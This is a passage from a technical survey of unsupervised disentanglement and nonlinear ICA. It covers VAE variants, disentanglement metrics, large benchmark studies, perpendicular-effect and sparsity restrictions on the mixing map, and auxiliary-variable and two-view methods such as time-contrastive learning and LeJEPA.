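Another test varied how often each combination of two pose factors appeared in a set of synthetic faces. β-TCVAE could still recover correlated factors, though less often than independent ones. Exactly independent components cannot match correlated factors one for one, so something other than the independence penalty must have contributed.

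Chen and colleagues listed 15 attributes that β-TCVAE discovered in photographs of celebrities, including baldness and face width. Some components combined attributes, such as a moustache with glasses or a smile with a shadow. Someone who looked at only one end of such a component could easily name it too narrowly.

### How researchers score disentanglement

Thousands of models are hard to compare by looking at images, so researchers use datasets with known factors and score how well each model's components match those factors. Higgins and colleagues generate pairs of images that share the value of one factor and differ in the others. They average the absolute differences between the two images' codes over many pairs, then train a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from that average. The classifier's accuracy is the BetaVAE score.

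Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100 per cent on the classifier-based metric even though it used only three components, for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation. When orientation is the fixed factor, the classifier can identify it by elimination because the other three factors all vary. To compute their FactorVAE score, they instead take a batch in which one factor is fixed, find the component that varies least relative to its usual spread, and predict the fixed factor from that component alone.

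Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, they calculate how much information each component carries about it, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average over all factors. For example, a position factor with 32 equally common values has an entropy of 3.47 nats. If one component carries 3.0 nats about position and the next highest carries 0.2, the gap is 2.8/3.47 = 0.81. If two components carry 1.5 nats each, the gap is zero, even though the code may determine the position exactly. The MIG therefore penalises rotated codes even when they keep all the information.

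These scores measure different things. Locatello and colleagues compared six of them and found that all except modularity correlated strongly with one another on dSprites (a set of simple white shapes) and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets.

### The 12,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues used these scores to compare β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, the two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which keeps the whole divergence term near a target that rises during training. They trained each method on seven datasets, at six regularisation strengths and with 50 random seeds, for 12,600 models in all. The datasets were four collections of simple objects, including cars and toys, and three versions of dSprites with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. All models had the same convolutional architecture and ten components.

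The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. For each dataset, Locatello and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the score from the objective alone, which explained 37 per cent of the variance on average. Predicting from the combination of objective and penalty strength raised this to 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent, so a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

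The percentages depend on the methods and penalty strengths compared. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six strengths in advance, and some methods might have done better with different ones. But the methods overlap too consistently for the choice of penalty to be the main explanation for success. Locatello and colleagues later extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same main conclusions.

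They also tested whether disentanglement helps a classifier learn from few examples. They divided the classifier's average accuracy with 100 training examples by its accuracy with 10,000, and better disentanglement scores did not reliably raise this ratio. The result doesn't rule out benefits for interpretation, which they did not test.

### Independent samples, correlated means

In practice, people usually use the means as the representation instead of the sampled codes, because they don't want random noise in it. Locatello and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to both and calculated the total correlation of each. As regularisation became stronger, total correlation generally fell for the sampled codes and rose for the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because its loss directly penalises correlated means.

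The covariance formula from DIP-VAE suggests how this can happen. The encoder's noise is independent across components, so it adds to their variances but not to their covariances. More noise therefore dilutes the correlation between sampled codes without affecting the correlation between means. In this made-up example, both components have the same variances:

| Penalty | Variance of means | Variance of noise | Covariance | Correlation of sampled codes | Correlation of means |
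|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

With the stronger penalty, the correlation in the sampled codes falls by more than half, but the correlation in the means, which users inspect, doubles. A low total correlation during training therefore does not guarantee that the means are even uncorrelated.

### Choosing a model without labels

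Because runs vary so much, a user needs a way to find the good ones. Locatello and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error, the divergence term, the overall VAE loss or the estimated total correlation could be used to identify them, but none correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores.

They then tested whether good settings transfer. They picked the objective and penalty strength that scored best for one seed, metric and dataset, used them with a different seed, and compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The table shows how often the transferred setting did at least as well over 10,000 trials.

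| Transferred setting applied to | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| The same metric and dataset | 80.7% |
| A different metric, the same dataset | 62.6% |
| The same metric, a different dataset | 59.3% |
| A different metric and a different dataset | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50 per cent. The 80.7 per cent is respectable, but it requires known factors for the same dataset the user wants to interpret. Someone who tunes a method on labelled toy images and then applies it to unlabelled data is closer to the situation in the third row, or the fourth if the tuning score doesn't measure what they care about. Even with a good setting, the user still has to choose between random seeds.

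*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan et al., 2020) proposes training several copies of a model with different seeds and preferring those whose components match those of other runs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2020) suggests exploring such techniques further.

Agreement between runs is useful evidence if bad runs fail in different ways. If one run returns position and colour while others return various blends of them, the blends will match each other poorly. But agreement only measures statistical identifiability, so a blend that training reliably favours would also get a high rating. Whether agreement indicates the true factors therefore depends on what determines the axes a VAE learns.

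### How the noise picks axes

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) trace the choice of axes to a restriction on the encoder. Encoders usually output a separate variance for each component and no correlations, mainly for convenience. If the encoder could output any normal distribution, rotating the code and undoing the rotation in the decoder would leave the loss unchanged. But rotating noise with unequal variances makes it correlated, and these encoders cannot produce correlated noise. The rotated model therefore has to use different noise, which can raise its loss.

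A simplified version of their argument shows the size of the effect. Let ℓⱼ be the distance that the decoded image moves, in pixel space, when component j changes by one unit. With a squared reconstruction error and small noise, the part of the loss that depends on the noise is approximately

½ Σⱼ σⱼ² ℓⱼ² − ½ Σⱼ log σⱼ².

The first sum is the reconstruction error caused by noise, and the second comes from the divergence term, which decreases as noise increases. Their total is smallest when σⱼ = 1/ℓⱼ, so components with a large effect on the image get little noise. The total is then Σⱼ log ℓⱼ plus a constant. Rotating the code changes the lengths ℓⱼ, and their product is smallest when the components move the image in perpendicular directions.

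Suppose that position moves the image by 30 units and colour by 10, in perpendicular directions. If one component encodes position and another encodes colour, the loss is log 30 + log 10 = 5.70. After a 45-degree rotation, each component moves the image by √500, or about 22.4 units, and the loss is 6.21. The unmixed code's loss is lower by 0.51 nats per image, although the components are equally independent in both codes.

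If position and colour each moved the image by 20 units, a rotation would not change these lengths, and the original and rotated codes would have the same loss. Horan and colleagues' white square is an example. If the effects of two factors are not perpendicular, the components that give the lowest loss will be mixtures of the factors.

Rolínek and colleagues prove their result for a simplified loss in which the encoder either represents a component precisely or fills it with noise that the decoder ignores. They show that this loss closely matches the full one from early in training. According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Reizinger and colleagues (2022) and Allen (2024) have since proved that the encoder's independent noise favours perpendicular directions.

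### Changing the images to change the axes

If this explanation is right, a small change to the images should be enough to make VAEs learn the wrong axes. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this on dSprites and Shapes3D in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They first proved that a linear VAE, in a simplified setting, uses the principal axes of the data. A nonlinear VAE responds to local variation between similar images, so a slight change to each image can alter the axes the VAE learns without changing the overall variation much.

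They trained several β-VAEs on the original images and selected the most and least disentangled. They then froze both encoders and trained a network to add a small pattern to each image, based on the image's true factors. Training adjusted the patterns so that a decoder could rebuild the images more accurately from the entangled codes and less accurately from the disentangled ones. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, and each image's true factors stayed the same. As a control, they added random pixel noise of the same maximum size.

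The table gives the mean MIG over ten new training runs for each method.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

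On Shapes3D, the targeted patterns lowered β-VAE's score almost to the 0.06 of a plain autoencoder, while random noise did no harm. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone also lowered the scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the targeted patterns did. Retuning the regularisation strength did not generally restore disentanglement. Much stronger regularisation restored some, but only once models began to drop components.

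PCL, which is not a VAE and learns from the order of observations in time, performed about as well on the altered images as on the originals, so the factors could still be recovered with extra information. But SlowVAE, a VAE that also uses time, fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on Shapes3D. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that even this method, which has a proof of identifiability, owed much of its success to the same local structure.

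Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design the patterns to cause failure. Their experiment shows that success on these benchmarks depended on a convenient feature of the images, but they leave open how often natural data have that feature. The experiment also suggests that agreement between runs could mislead, since several VAEs trained on the altered images could learn the same wrong axes.

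### Work from 2025 and 2026

Independence penalties are still in use. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) treats the total correlation as the effective term for disentanglement. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits the total correlation into smaller terms and calls the role of the mutual information controversial. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on mutual information, performance didn't change significantly. Splitting the total correlation further may help training, but it cannot remove the ambiguity that the impossibility theorem describes.

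*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* directly tests how much the encoder's noise matters. It notes that ordinary normalizing flows are under the same pressure towards independence as VAEs but generally don't disentangle. The experiment keeps the β-VAE loss but replaces the encoder's separate normal distributions with a flow, which can produce correlated noise. If independence were enough, this more flexible encoder should disentangle at least as well, since it can match the prior more closely.

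| Dataset | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE with flow encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, mean MIG | 0.107 | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.044 |
| Shapes3D, mean MIG | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.290 | 0.062 |

The flow encoder reduced β-VAE's MIG by more than half on both datasets. Other scores fell too, though on dSprites the FactorVAE score dropped only from 0.652 to 0.602, well within the spread between seeds. A flow encoder may also change training in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of perpendicular directions. But together with the results on the altered images, it is strong evidence that the form of the noise accounts for much of what researchers had credited to independence. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE still had higher average MIGs than β-VAE, so penalising total correlation may help somewhat.

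The paper presents its results as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but they are compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues because the paper's guarantee restricts how the factors may act on the data. Choosing between runs also remains a practical problem. In these 2026 experiments, β-TCVAE's MIG on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of 0.241 across ten seeds, nearly as large as its mean of 0.290.

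## Restricting how factors act on the data

Independence is an assumption about how often each combination of factor values occurs, and it cannot identify the factors when the mixing is nonlinear. The alternative is to restrict the mixing map, which determines how each factor affects the data. Linearity is the oldest such restriction, but neither rendering an image nor encoding it with a deep network is usually linear. Several groups have therefore looked for weaker restrictions that still identify the factors.

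### Perpendicular effects

Changing one factor sᵢ slightly while holding the others fixed moves the data in the direction ∂f/∂sᵢ, column i of the Jacobian J of the mixing map f. Gresele and colleagues introduced independent mechanism analysis, which assumes that these columns are perpendicular at every point. Their motivating example is a room with several speakers and microphones. Each speaker's effect on the recordings depends on where that speaker stands, and speakers don't normally coordinate their positions with each other or with the microphones.

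They also note that independently chosen random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The angle between two such directions typically differs from a right angle by about half a degree in the 12,288-dimensional space of 64-by-64 colour images, and by about seven degrees in a 64-dimensional latent space. This is only a rough motivation, since real factors often change the same pixels and their effects are far from random.

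The following contrast measures how far a mixing map is from satisfying the assumption at a point s:

c(s) = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J|.

The determinant gives the volume of a box whose edges are the columns of J, and the product of the column lengths gives the volume of a rectangular box with the same edge lengths. Slanting a box reduces its volume, so the contrast is never negative and is zero only if the columns are perpendicular. For two factors whose effects meet at an angle φ, the contrast is −log sin φ, which is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.14 at 60 and 0.35 at 45. Averaging c(s) over the factors' distribution gives the overall contrast C.

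Reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately leaves the contrast C unchanged, and these are exactly the ambiguities that a disentangled representation allows. Rotating the data also leaves C unchanged, but stretching it in one direction generally does not. An encoder can therefore turn perpendicular effects on pixels into effects on latent codes that are not perpendicular, so applying the method to latent codes requires a different assumption from applying it to images.

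The contrast distinguishes the three whitenings of the correlated Gaussian codes, which all had the same likelihood. It is 0 for principal-axis whitening, 0.15 for Cholesky whitening and 0.22 for symmetric whitening, so adding it to a flow's Gaussian loss would select the principal axes in this example. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* accordingly describes the assumption as a local, nonlinear analogue of principal component analysis. The selected components are position and colour only if the encoder gave them perpendicular effects. With either of the other two encoders, the contrast would select blends of the two.

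### Which false solutions the contrast excludes

Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has a positive contrast if at least two observed variables depend on each other. This is because a Darmois solution has a triangular Jacobian, and a triangular matrix can have perpendicular columns only if it is diagonal. With a diagonal Jacobian, each observed variable would depend on just one component, so the observed variables would be independent.

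The contrast therefore distinguishes the true mixing map from every Darmois solution if the true map's contrast is zero, but it can favour the wrong solution if the true map's contrast is positive. In the table below, position s₁ and colour s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The Darmois construction, starting from x₁, returns the same two false components for both mixing maps.

| Mixing map | Angle between the effects of position and colour | Contrast of position and colour | Contrast of the false components |
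|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, x₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2 | 90° | 0 | 0.13 |
| x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ | 45° | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The second mixing map is the one from the earlier Darmois example. Both solutions fit its data perfectly, but the false one has a better contrast value. Whitening the data first would solve this problem because this mixing is linear, but a nonlinear map can change the angles between the factors' effects differently at every point.

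The approach can still work when its assumption is violated. Gresele and colleagues used random neural networks to mix five factors, with 20 networks at each of three depths. Deeper networks had higher contrasts, but the corresponding Darmois solutions typically had even higher ones.

A second theorem concerns the rotated-Gaussian maps, which turn each factor into a normal variable, rotate the result and convert back. If the true mixing map is conformal, meaning that it preserves all angles, the false solution has a positive contrast whenever the rotation blends at least one non-Gaussian factor with others. In the earlier example with a 30-degree rotation, the effects of the two false components meet at 83 degrees for the disc at (0.3, 0.5) and at 52 degrees for the disc at (0.1, 0.5), so they are nearly perpendicular near the middle of the range and much less so towards the edge.

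Polar coordinates show why the conditions matter. If the factors are a distance r and an angle θ, and the data are x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ, the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and r. When r and θ are uniform, x and y are dependent, so the first theorem applies and excludes the Darmois solutions. But r can also have a distribution that makes x and y independent Gaussians. Then (r, θ) and (x, y) are both pairs of independent components with perpendicular effects, so we cannot use the likelihood or the contrast to choose between them.

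The two theorems rule out the best-known families of false solutions, but others might remain. Gresele and colleagues say that they do not have a full identifiability result.

### Equal fit, unequal recovery

They also tested whether the contrast helps a flow find the factors. The factors were uniform, and random conformal maps mixed them. The flows were trained to maximise

E[log p(x)] − λC,

where λ = 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood. For 5 and for 7 factors, they trained 50 models at each of λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. Most models fitted the density well at every setting, although some 7-factor models were outliers. The models with λ above zero recovered the factors better, as measured both by the mean correlation coefficient and by a comparison of the Jacobians of the true mixing map and the learned unmixing map. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 made little further difference.

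Gresele and colleagues present these results in plots. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives numbers for a similar comparison with six independent factors:

| Method | Mean correlation coefficient | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood only | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Flow with the contrast as a penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 |

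The unpenalised flow had a fairly high correlation of 0.71, but its mutual information gap of 0.08 shows that its components were still heavily mixed. The VAEs did better than that flow, which fits the finding that their noise favours perpendicular effects.

A flexible model without a restriction can do worse than a linear one. Gresele and colleagues ran FastICA, a linear method, on their nonlinear mixtures. It recovered the factors less well than the penalised flows but consistently better than the unpenalised ones. When the true mixing was linear, both kinds of flow fitted the data equally well, but the penalised flows recovered the factors almost perfectly and the unpenalised flows failed to separate them.

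The main experiments used true mixing maps built to satisfy the assumption. The results therefore show that the penalty works when the assumption holds, but not how often real data satisfy it. The computation required for each training step also grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* calls applying the method directly to images computationally prohibitive and leaves a scalable version as an open problem.

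Unlabelled data may reveal some violations of the assumption that the factors have perpendicular effects. With d factors, the assumption imposes d(d − 1)/2 equations at every point, and matching the density imposes one more, while the mixing map has only d unknown functions. Two factors give two equations for two functions, so a perpendicular map may fit the data even when the true map is not perpendicular. Three factors give four equations for three functions, so an exact perpendicular fit should be rare unless the assumption is true. This is a rough count, not a proof. If no model achieves both a good fit and a low contrast, the user has some reason to doubt the assumption, although poor optimisation could produce the same result.

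### What mathematicians have proved for each class of maps

Buchholz and colleagues asked which classes of mixing maps identify independent factors completely. Their strongest result is for conformal maps, which are identifiable up to shifts, a common scale and signed permutations when there are three or more factors, at most one factor is Gaussian, and the densities meet mild conditions. For two factors, they prove the same if each factor has a bounded range and a density bounded away from zero and infinity.

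Conformal maps are identifiable largely because they are rigid. Liouville's theorem limits conformal maps between spaces of the same dimension, when that dimension is at least three, to combinations of shifts, rotations or reflections, uniform scaling and at most one inversion, which turns a neighbourhood of a point inside out. More conformal maps are possible when a few factors trace out a curved surface in a space with many more dimensions, as in images.

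Orthogonal maps only require the factors to have perpendicular effects, so they are much more flexible. For example, we can divide eight factors into four pairs and apply a different two-dimensional conformal map to each pair. Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker property for this class, which they call local identifiability. Suppose the mixing map changes gradually, and we know the initial map and, at all times, how the map acts near the ends of the factors' ranges. If the map stays orthogonal and changes smoothly enough, unlabelled data determine how it acts everywhere else.

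An unrestricted map fails this test because of the rotations that turn around an inner point and fade out before the edges. The theorem rules out such deformations for orthogonal maps, but it does not rule out a separate false solution that no smooth path connects to the true one. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that orthogonal maps are fully identifiable in typical cases, with exceptions such as data whose distribution is unchanged by any rotation.

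| Restriction on the mixing map | What the map does locally | Result for independent factors |
|---|---|---|
| Locally isometric | Preserves lengths and angles | Identifiable if at most one factor is Gaussian |
| Conformal | Preserves angles | Identifiable under the conditions above |
| Orthogonal | Gives the factors perpendicular effects | Locally identifiable; full identifiability is a conjecture |
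| Volume-preserving | Preserves volume | Not identifiable |

A user needs some knowledge of the factors to apply the local result directly, such as labels at the start and near the ends of each range. The result explains why orthogonality is a promising restriction, but it doesn't guarantee that a flow trained from scratch on unlabelled codes will find the factors.

### Factors that affect different measurements

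Another approach restricts which observed variables each factor affects. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume "structural sparsity", which means that for every factor, there is a set of observed variables whose only common influence is that factor. For example, let x₁ depend on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₃ and s₁. Each variable mixes two factors, but x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃.

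The training procedure then searches the mixing maps that fit the data for the one whose Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers independent factors, up to reordering and separate rescaling, if the Jacobian also varies enough from point to point. The intuition is that blending the factors would add nonzero entries to the Jacobian.

A version of the theorem covers linear mixtures of Gaussian factors, which ordinary ICA cannot separate. But it doesn't identify the factors behind the two-coordinate Gaussian codes with a correlation of 0.6. Those codes could come from z₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ and z₂ = s₂, or from z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂. Both mixtures have three nonzero coefficients, so preferring the sparser one doesn't settle which is correct. Neither satisfies structural sparsity, which for two factors and two measurements requires each measurement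 to depend on only one factor.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from image experiments that their conditions may hold in a number of practical settings, but the conditions fail for the disc images. A pixel counts as depending on a factor if changing the factor changes the pixel for at least some values of the factors. Every pixel that the disc can cover therefore depends on both position and colour, so no set of pixels singles out either one. Structural sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a latent code preserves the angles between effects but usually destroys any sparse pattern, so the assumption is doubtful for codes in which each coordinate takes part in many patterns.

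*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) brings several such conditions together. It defines factors entirely by how they act on the data, so a guarantee remains valid if the factors become dependent because some combinations of their values become more common. A factor may also have several dimensions, such as one that contains everything about an object.

The strictest of their conditions requires different factors to affect separate sets of observed variables in each observation, which also makes the factors' effects perpendicular. Two discs that never overlap satisfy the condition, because each pixel responds to at most one disc in any one image, though different discs may affect it in different images. The theorem then guarantees one block of components per disc. It doesn't guarantee that position and colour are separated within a block, since both affect the pixels at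 the disc's rim.

A weaker condition allows two factors to affect some of the same pixels, as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. Position and colour still fail this condition, because slightly moving a plain disc changes only its rim, while changing its colour affects the whole disc, including the rim. Matthes and colleagues also propose a "sparsity gap", which requires the true factors to give a strictly sparser Jacobian than any blend of them. They acknowledge that this is intractable to optimise directly and investigate a substitute loss.

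A user can check whether a trained decoder satisfies the condition by looking at which pixels each of its components affects, but the theorems also require the true mixing map to satisfy it.

### Giving up independence

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* keeps the assumption of perpendicular effects but replaces independence with the assumption that all combinations of factor values can occur, within a bounded range for each factor. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. With an extra condition on how factors act jointly, these assumptions make the factors identifiable up to reordering and separate rescaling.

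The paper illustrates the second assumption with a ball on a field. We can describe the ball's position by its coordinates x and y, or by its distance and direction from a central point. Both pairs have perpendicular effects. On a rectangular field, only x and y can take all combinations of their values, because the ball can be farther from the central point toward a corner than toward a side. The assumption therefore selects x and y.

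This choice depends on the shape of the field. Suppose the field is a quarter of a ring, between 10 and 50 metres from a fixed point. Every distance in that range now occurs with every direction, while x = 45 and y = 45 each occur but never together. The same assumption therefore selects distance and direction, although spectators would still describe the ball's position as before.

Users can partly check the assumption by seeing whether the learned components fill a box, but limited data may leave gaps. Dividing the ranges of nine factors into four parts each gives 262,144 combinations, far more than the 10,000 points per dataset in the paper's experiments.

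Perpendicular effects and a full set of combinations are still not enough. Suppose position and colour both run from 0 to 1, occur in all combinations, and move the data at equal rates in perpendicular directions. Define

v = s₂ + 0.2 sin(πs₂) cos(πs₁),

and let u label the curves that cross the lines of constant v at right angles. The components u and v also occur in all combinations and have perpendicular effects. But v is not colour. For discs of the same colour, s₂ = 0.5, it falls from 0.7 at the left edge to 0.3 at the right.

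The paper's extra condition excludes such cases. It compares the directions in which two models' components move the data. If the relation between the two sets of directions stays constant when one component at a time changes from some point, it must also stay constant when several change together. Here, the directions agree at a corner of the square and stay aligned while only one component changes, but they turn relative to each other when both change. A model class that satisfies the condition therefore cannot contain both solutions. The rationale is that any joint effect should already be visible in the effects of the separate factors, since otherwise it would belong to a group of factors and to none of them individually.

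The theorem depends heavily on this condition. The proof first shows that, when the factors fill a box, the directions of any two perpendicular models of the same data must line up along the edges of the box. At a corner, changing one factor at a time therefore never alters how the two models' directions relate. The extra condition then requires the directions to line up everywhere, which is essentially the theorem's conclusion. The condition also applies to pairs of models, so it rules out the combination of (s₁, s₂) and (u, v) but does not determine which of the two to keep. The paper uses the same condition in its theorem for independent factors, so it does not settle the conjecture of Buchholz and colleagues, which covers orthogonal maps without this condition.

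The experimental results are better than this analysis might suggest. The experiments used 720 flows trained on synthetic data with 3, 6 or 9 factors, and half of the flows were trained on dependent factors. Flows with the contrast penalty usually recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones, and some of the mixing maps were not conformal. The penalty enforces only perpendicular effects, so the networks' limited flexibility or the optimiser probably helped exclude solutions like (u, v). Recovery was worse with nine factors. The paper attributes most failures to learned codes that fold over themselves. It describes an extra loss near the boundary that reduces this problem but uses some knowledge of the factors' range.

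The paper's theorems are consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues because the paper allows only a restricted class of mixing maps, as noted in its appendix. In the example with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, the true mixing map is outside this class, so the new guarantee does not apply.

### Whether human concepts have perpendicular effects

For the plain disc, position and colour have perpendicular effects. Both change the rim, but moving the disc changes its left and right sides in opposite ways, so the overlaps cancel. Other everyday concepts can have effects that are not perpendicular. The angles between effects are easy to calculate for a bright rectangle of fixed height on a dark background, because moving one of its vertical edges changes only the pixels near that edge.

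| Two numbers that describe the rectangle | Angle between their effects |
|---|---|
| Horizontal centre and width | 90° |
| Left edge and right edge | 90° |
| Left edge and width | 45° |

All three descriptions make sense to a person. The perpendicularity assumption rules out the third but does not distinguish between the first two. Independence is still useful here, because ICA can identify the first if the centre and the width vary independently and at most one of them is Gaussian. Perpendicularity is harder to justify for faces. Smiling and ageing, for instance, both deepen the lines around the eyes, and there is no obvious reason why their other effects should cancel this overlap.

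*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* avoids this difficulty by making perpendicular effects part of the definition of a meaningful concept, so no one has to verify them in a particular dataset. This is a legitimate choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting components will match the concepts people use. For example, under this definition a rectangle's left edge and width cannot both be concepts in the same representation, even though users enter those two numbers in many drawing programs.

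## Using pairs and sequences of unlabelled data

Restricting the mixing map is one way around the impossibility theorem, but the restrictions are hard to check on real data. Another way is to leave the mixing map almost unrestricted and use data in which the observations are related. Video frames have time stamps, a long recording can be divided into segments made under different conditions, and a program can crop the same photograph twice. None of this information requires anyone to label the factors.

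### Why a segment number helps

Suppose a film of the disc has two segments, and position s₁ and colour s₂ are independent normal variables in both. Each has a variance of 1 in the first segment. In the second, the disc moves more, so the variance of its position rises to 4, while the variance of its colour stays at 1. The 45-degree blends (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2 are independent in the first segment. In the second, their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 and each has a variance of 2.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A method that requires independence within each segment can therefore reject the blends.

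Segment numbers also rule out curved maps. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of the factors in the two segments, and let m be a smooth invertible map that preserves both distributions. The change-of-variables formula gives p₁(s) = p₁(m(s)) · |det m′(s)|, and the same holds for p₂. Dividing one equation by the other removes the determinant:

p₂(s)/p₁(s) = p₂(m(s))/p₁(m(s)).

In the example, the logarithm of this ratio is 3s₁²/8 − log 2, so m cannot change s₁². If only the colour's variance changes in a third segment, m cannot change s₂² either, so it can only flip the signs of s₁ and s₂. This rules out all the radius-dependent rotations that defeat any method based on a single Gaussian distribution.

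### Time-contrastive learning

In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka turned this idea into a training method called time-contrastive learning, which cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to identify each observation's segment. If the segments have equal length, the ideal classifier's log-odds for segment t against segment 1 are log p_t(x) − log p₁(x). The determinant of the mixing map appears in both densities and cancels, so the log-odds depend only on the factors' densities, however nonlinear the mixing is.

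The method assumes that the factors are independent within each segment. It also assumes that the log-density of factor i changes between segments only through a weight λᵢ(t) on some fixed function qᵢ(sᵢ). The log-odds are then

Σᵢ [λᵢ(t) − λᵢ(1)] · qᵢ(sᵢ) + a constant for each segment.

The key condition is that the weights vary enough across segments. In a table of the differences λᵢ(t) − λᵢ(1), with one row per segment and one column per factor, no column may be a linear combination of the others. This requires at least one more segment than there are factors. If position and colour always become more variable together and in the same proportion, the condition fails and we can recover only one combination of them from the classifier.

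When the condition holds, the features in the network's last hidden layer are a linear mixture of the qᵢ(sᵢ). Linear ICA can then separate them, provided the weights of different factors vary independently across segments. Each qᵢ(sᵢ) may contain less information than the factor sᵢ. If only variances change, qᵢ is the square, so the component for position has the same value for discs equally far to the left and right of centre.

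### An auxiliary variable in a VAE

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, which also contains the impossibility argument for dependent priors, replaces the segment number with any observed variable u, such as a time index or the type of sensor. A class label could also serve as u, but the method would then no longer be strictly label-free. The VAE's fixed prior becomes a product of densities pᵢ(sᵢ|u), whose parameters the model learns as functions of u. The divergence term in the loss then compares the encoder's output with the prior for that value of u.

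Each conditional density must belong to an exponential family, which means u affects the log-density only through weights on k fixed functions of the factor. For a normal distribution whose mean and variance both change, these functions are sᵢ and sᵢ², so k is 2. With n factors, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u whose weight differences form an invertible matrix. Two normal factors therefore need at least five values of u. The factors are then identifiable up to reordering and separate rescaling if the mixing map is injective, the model fits the data perfectly, and some smoothness conditions hold.

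If only the means change with u, k is 1 and the guarantee weakens to recovering the components up to a linear mixture. Suppose position and colour always have a variance of one but their averages drift during the day. At any hour, a rotated pair of components is just as independent as the original pair, so knowing the time of day does not help identify the original axes.

Both methods assume that the factors are independent given the extra information u, which is a weaker assumption than overall independence. For example, if u is the time of day, red discs may be more common on the left overall, as long as this is only because colour and position both depend on the time of day. If red discs are also more common on the left within each hour, the guarantee no longer applies.

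### Aligning two views

A second view can help even when the distribution of the factors never changes. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) learns from pairs of related observations, such as neighbouring video frames or two crops of one photograph. Like other joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), it trains an encoder, without a decoder, to give related observations similar codes or codes that predict each other. An encoder could meet this goal by giving every input the same code, so LeJEPA also pushes the distribution of codes towards a standard normal, which is also the target of Esser and colleagues' flow.

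Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, work out when this recovers the factors. Let s and s′ be the factors behind the two views, and let h be the overall map from factors to code. The idealised training problem is to minimise

L(h) = E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖²

among all maps for which h(s) is standard normal. Their "Gaussian world" has N independent standard normal factors, and each second view follows from the first by

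s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise. Every factor therefore has the same correlation ρ between views, and the second view has the same distribution as the first.

Since each component of the code has a variance of one, the loss equals 2N minus twice the sum of the components' correlations between views. Training therefore looks for functions of the factors that stay as correlated as possible. For a linear function, the correlation is ρ. For the square of a factor, averaging over the noise gives

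E[s₁′² − 1 | s₁] = ρ²s₁² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s₁² − 1),

so its correlation is only ρ². In general, the Hermite polynomials (s, s² − 1, s³ − 3s and so on, together with their products across factors) split any component into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and higher. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ. If a fraction w_d of a component's variance has degree d, its correlation between views is

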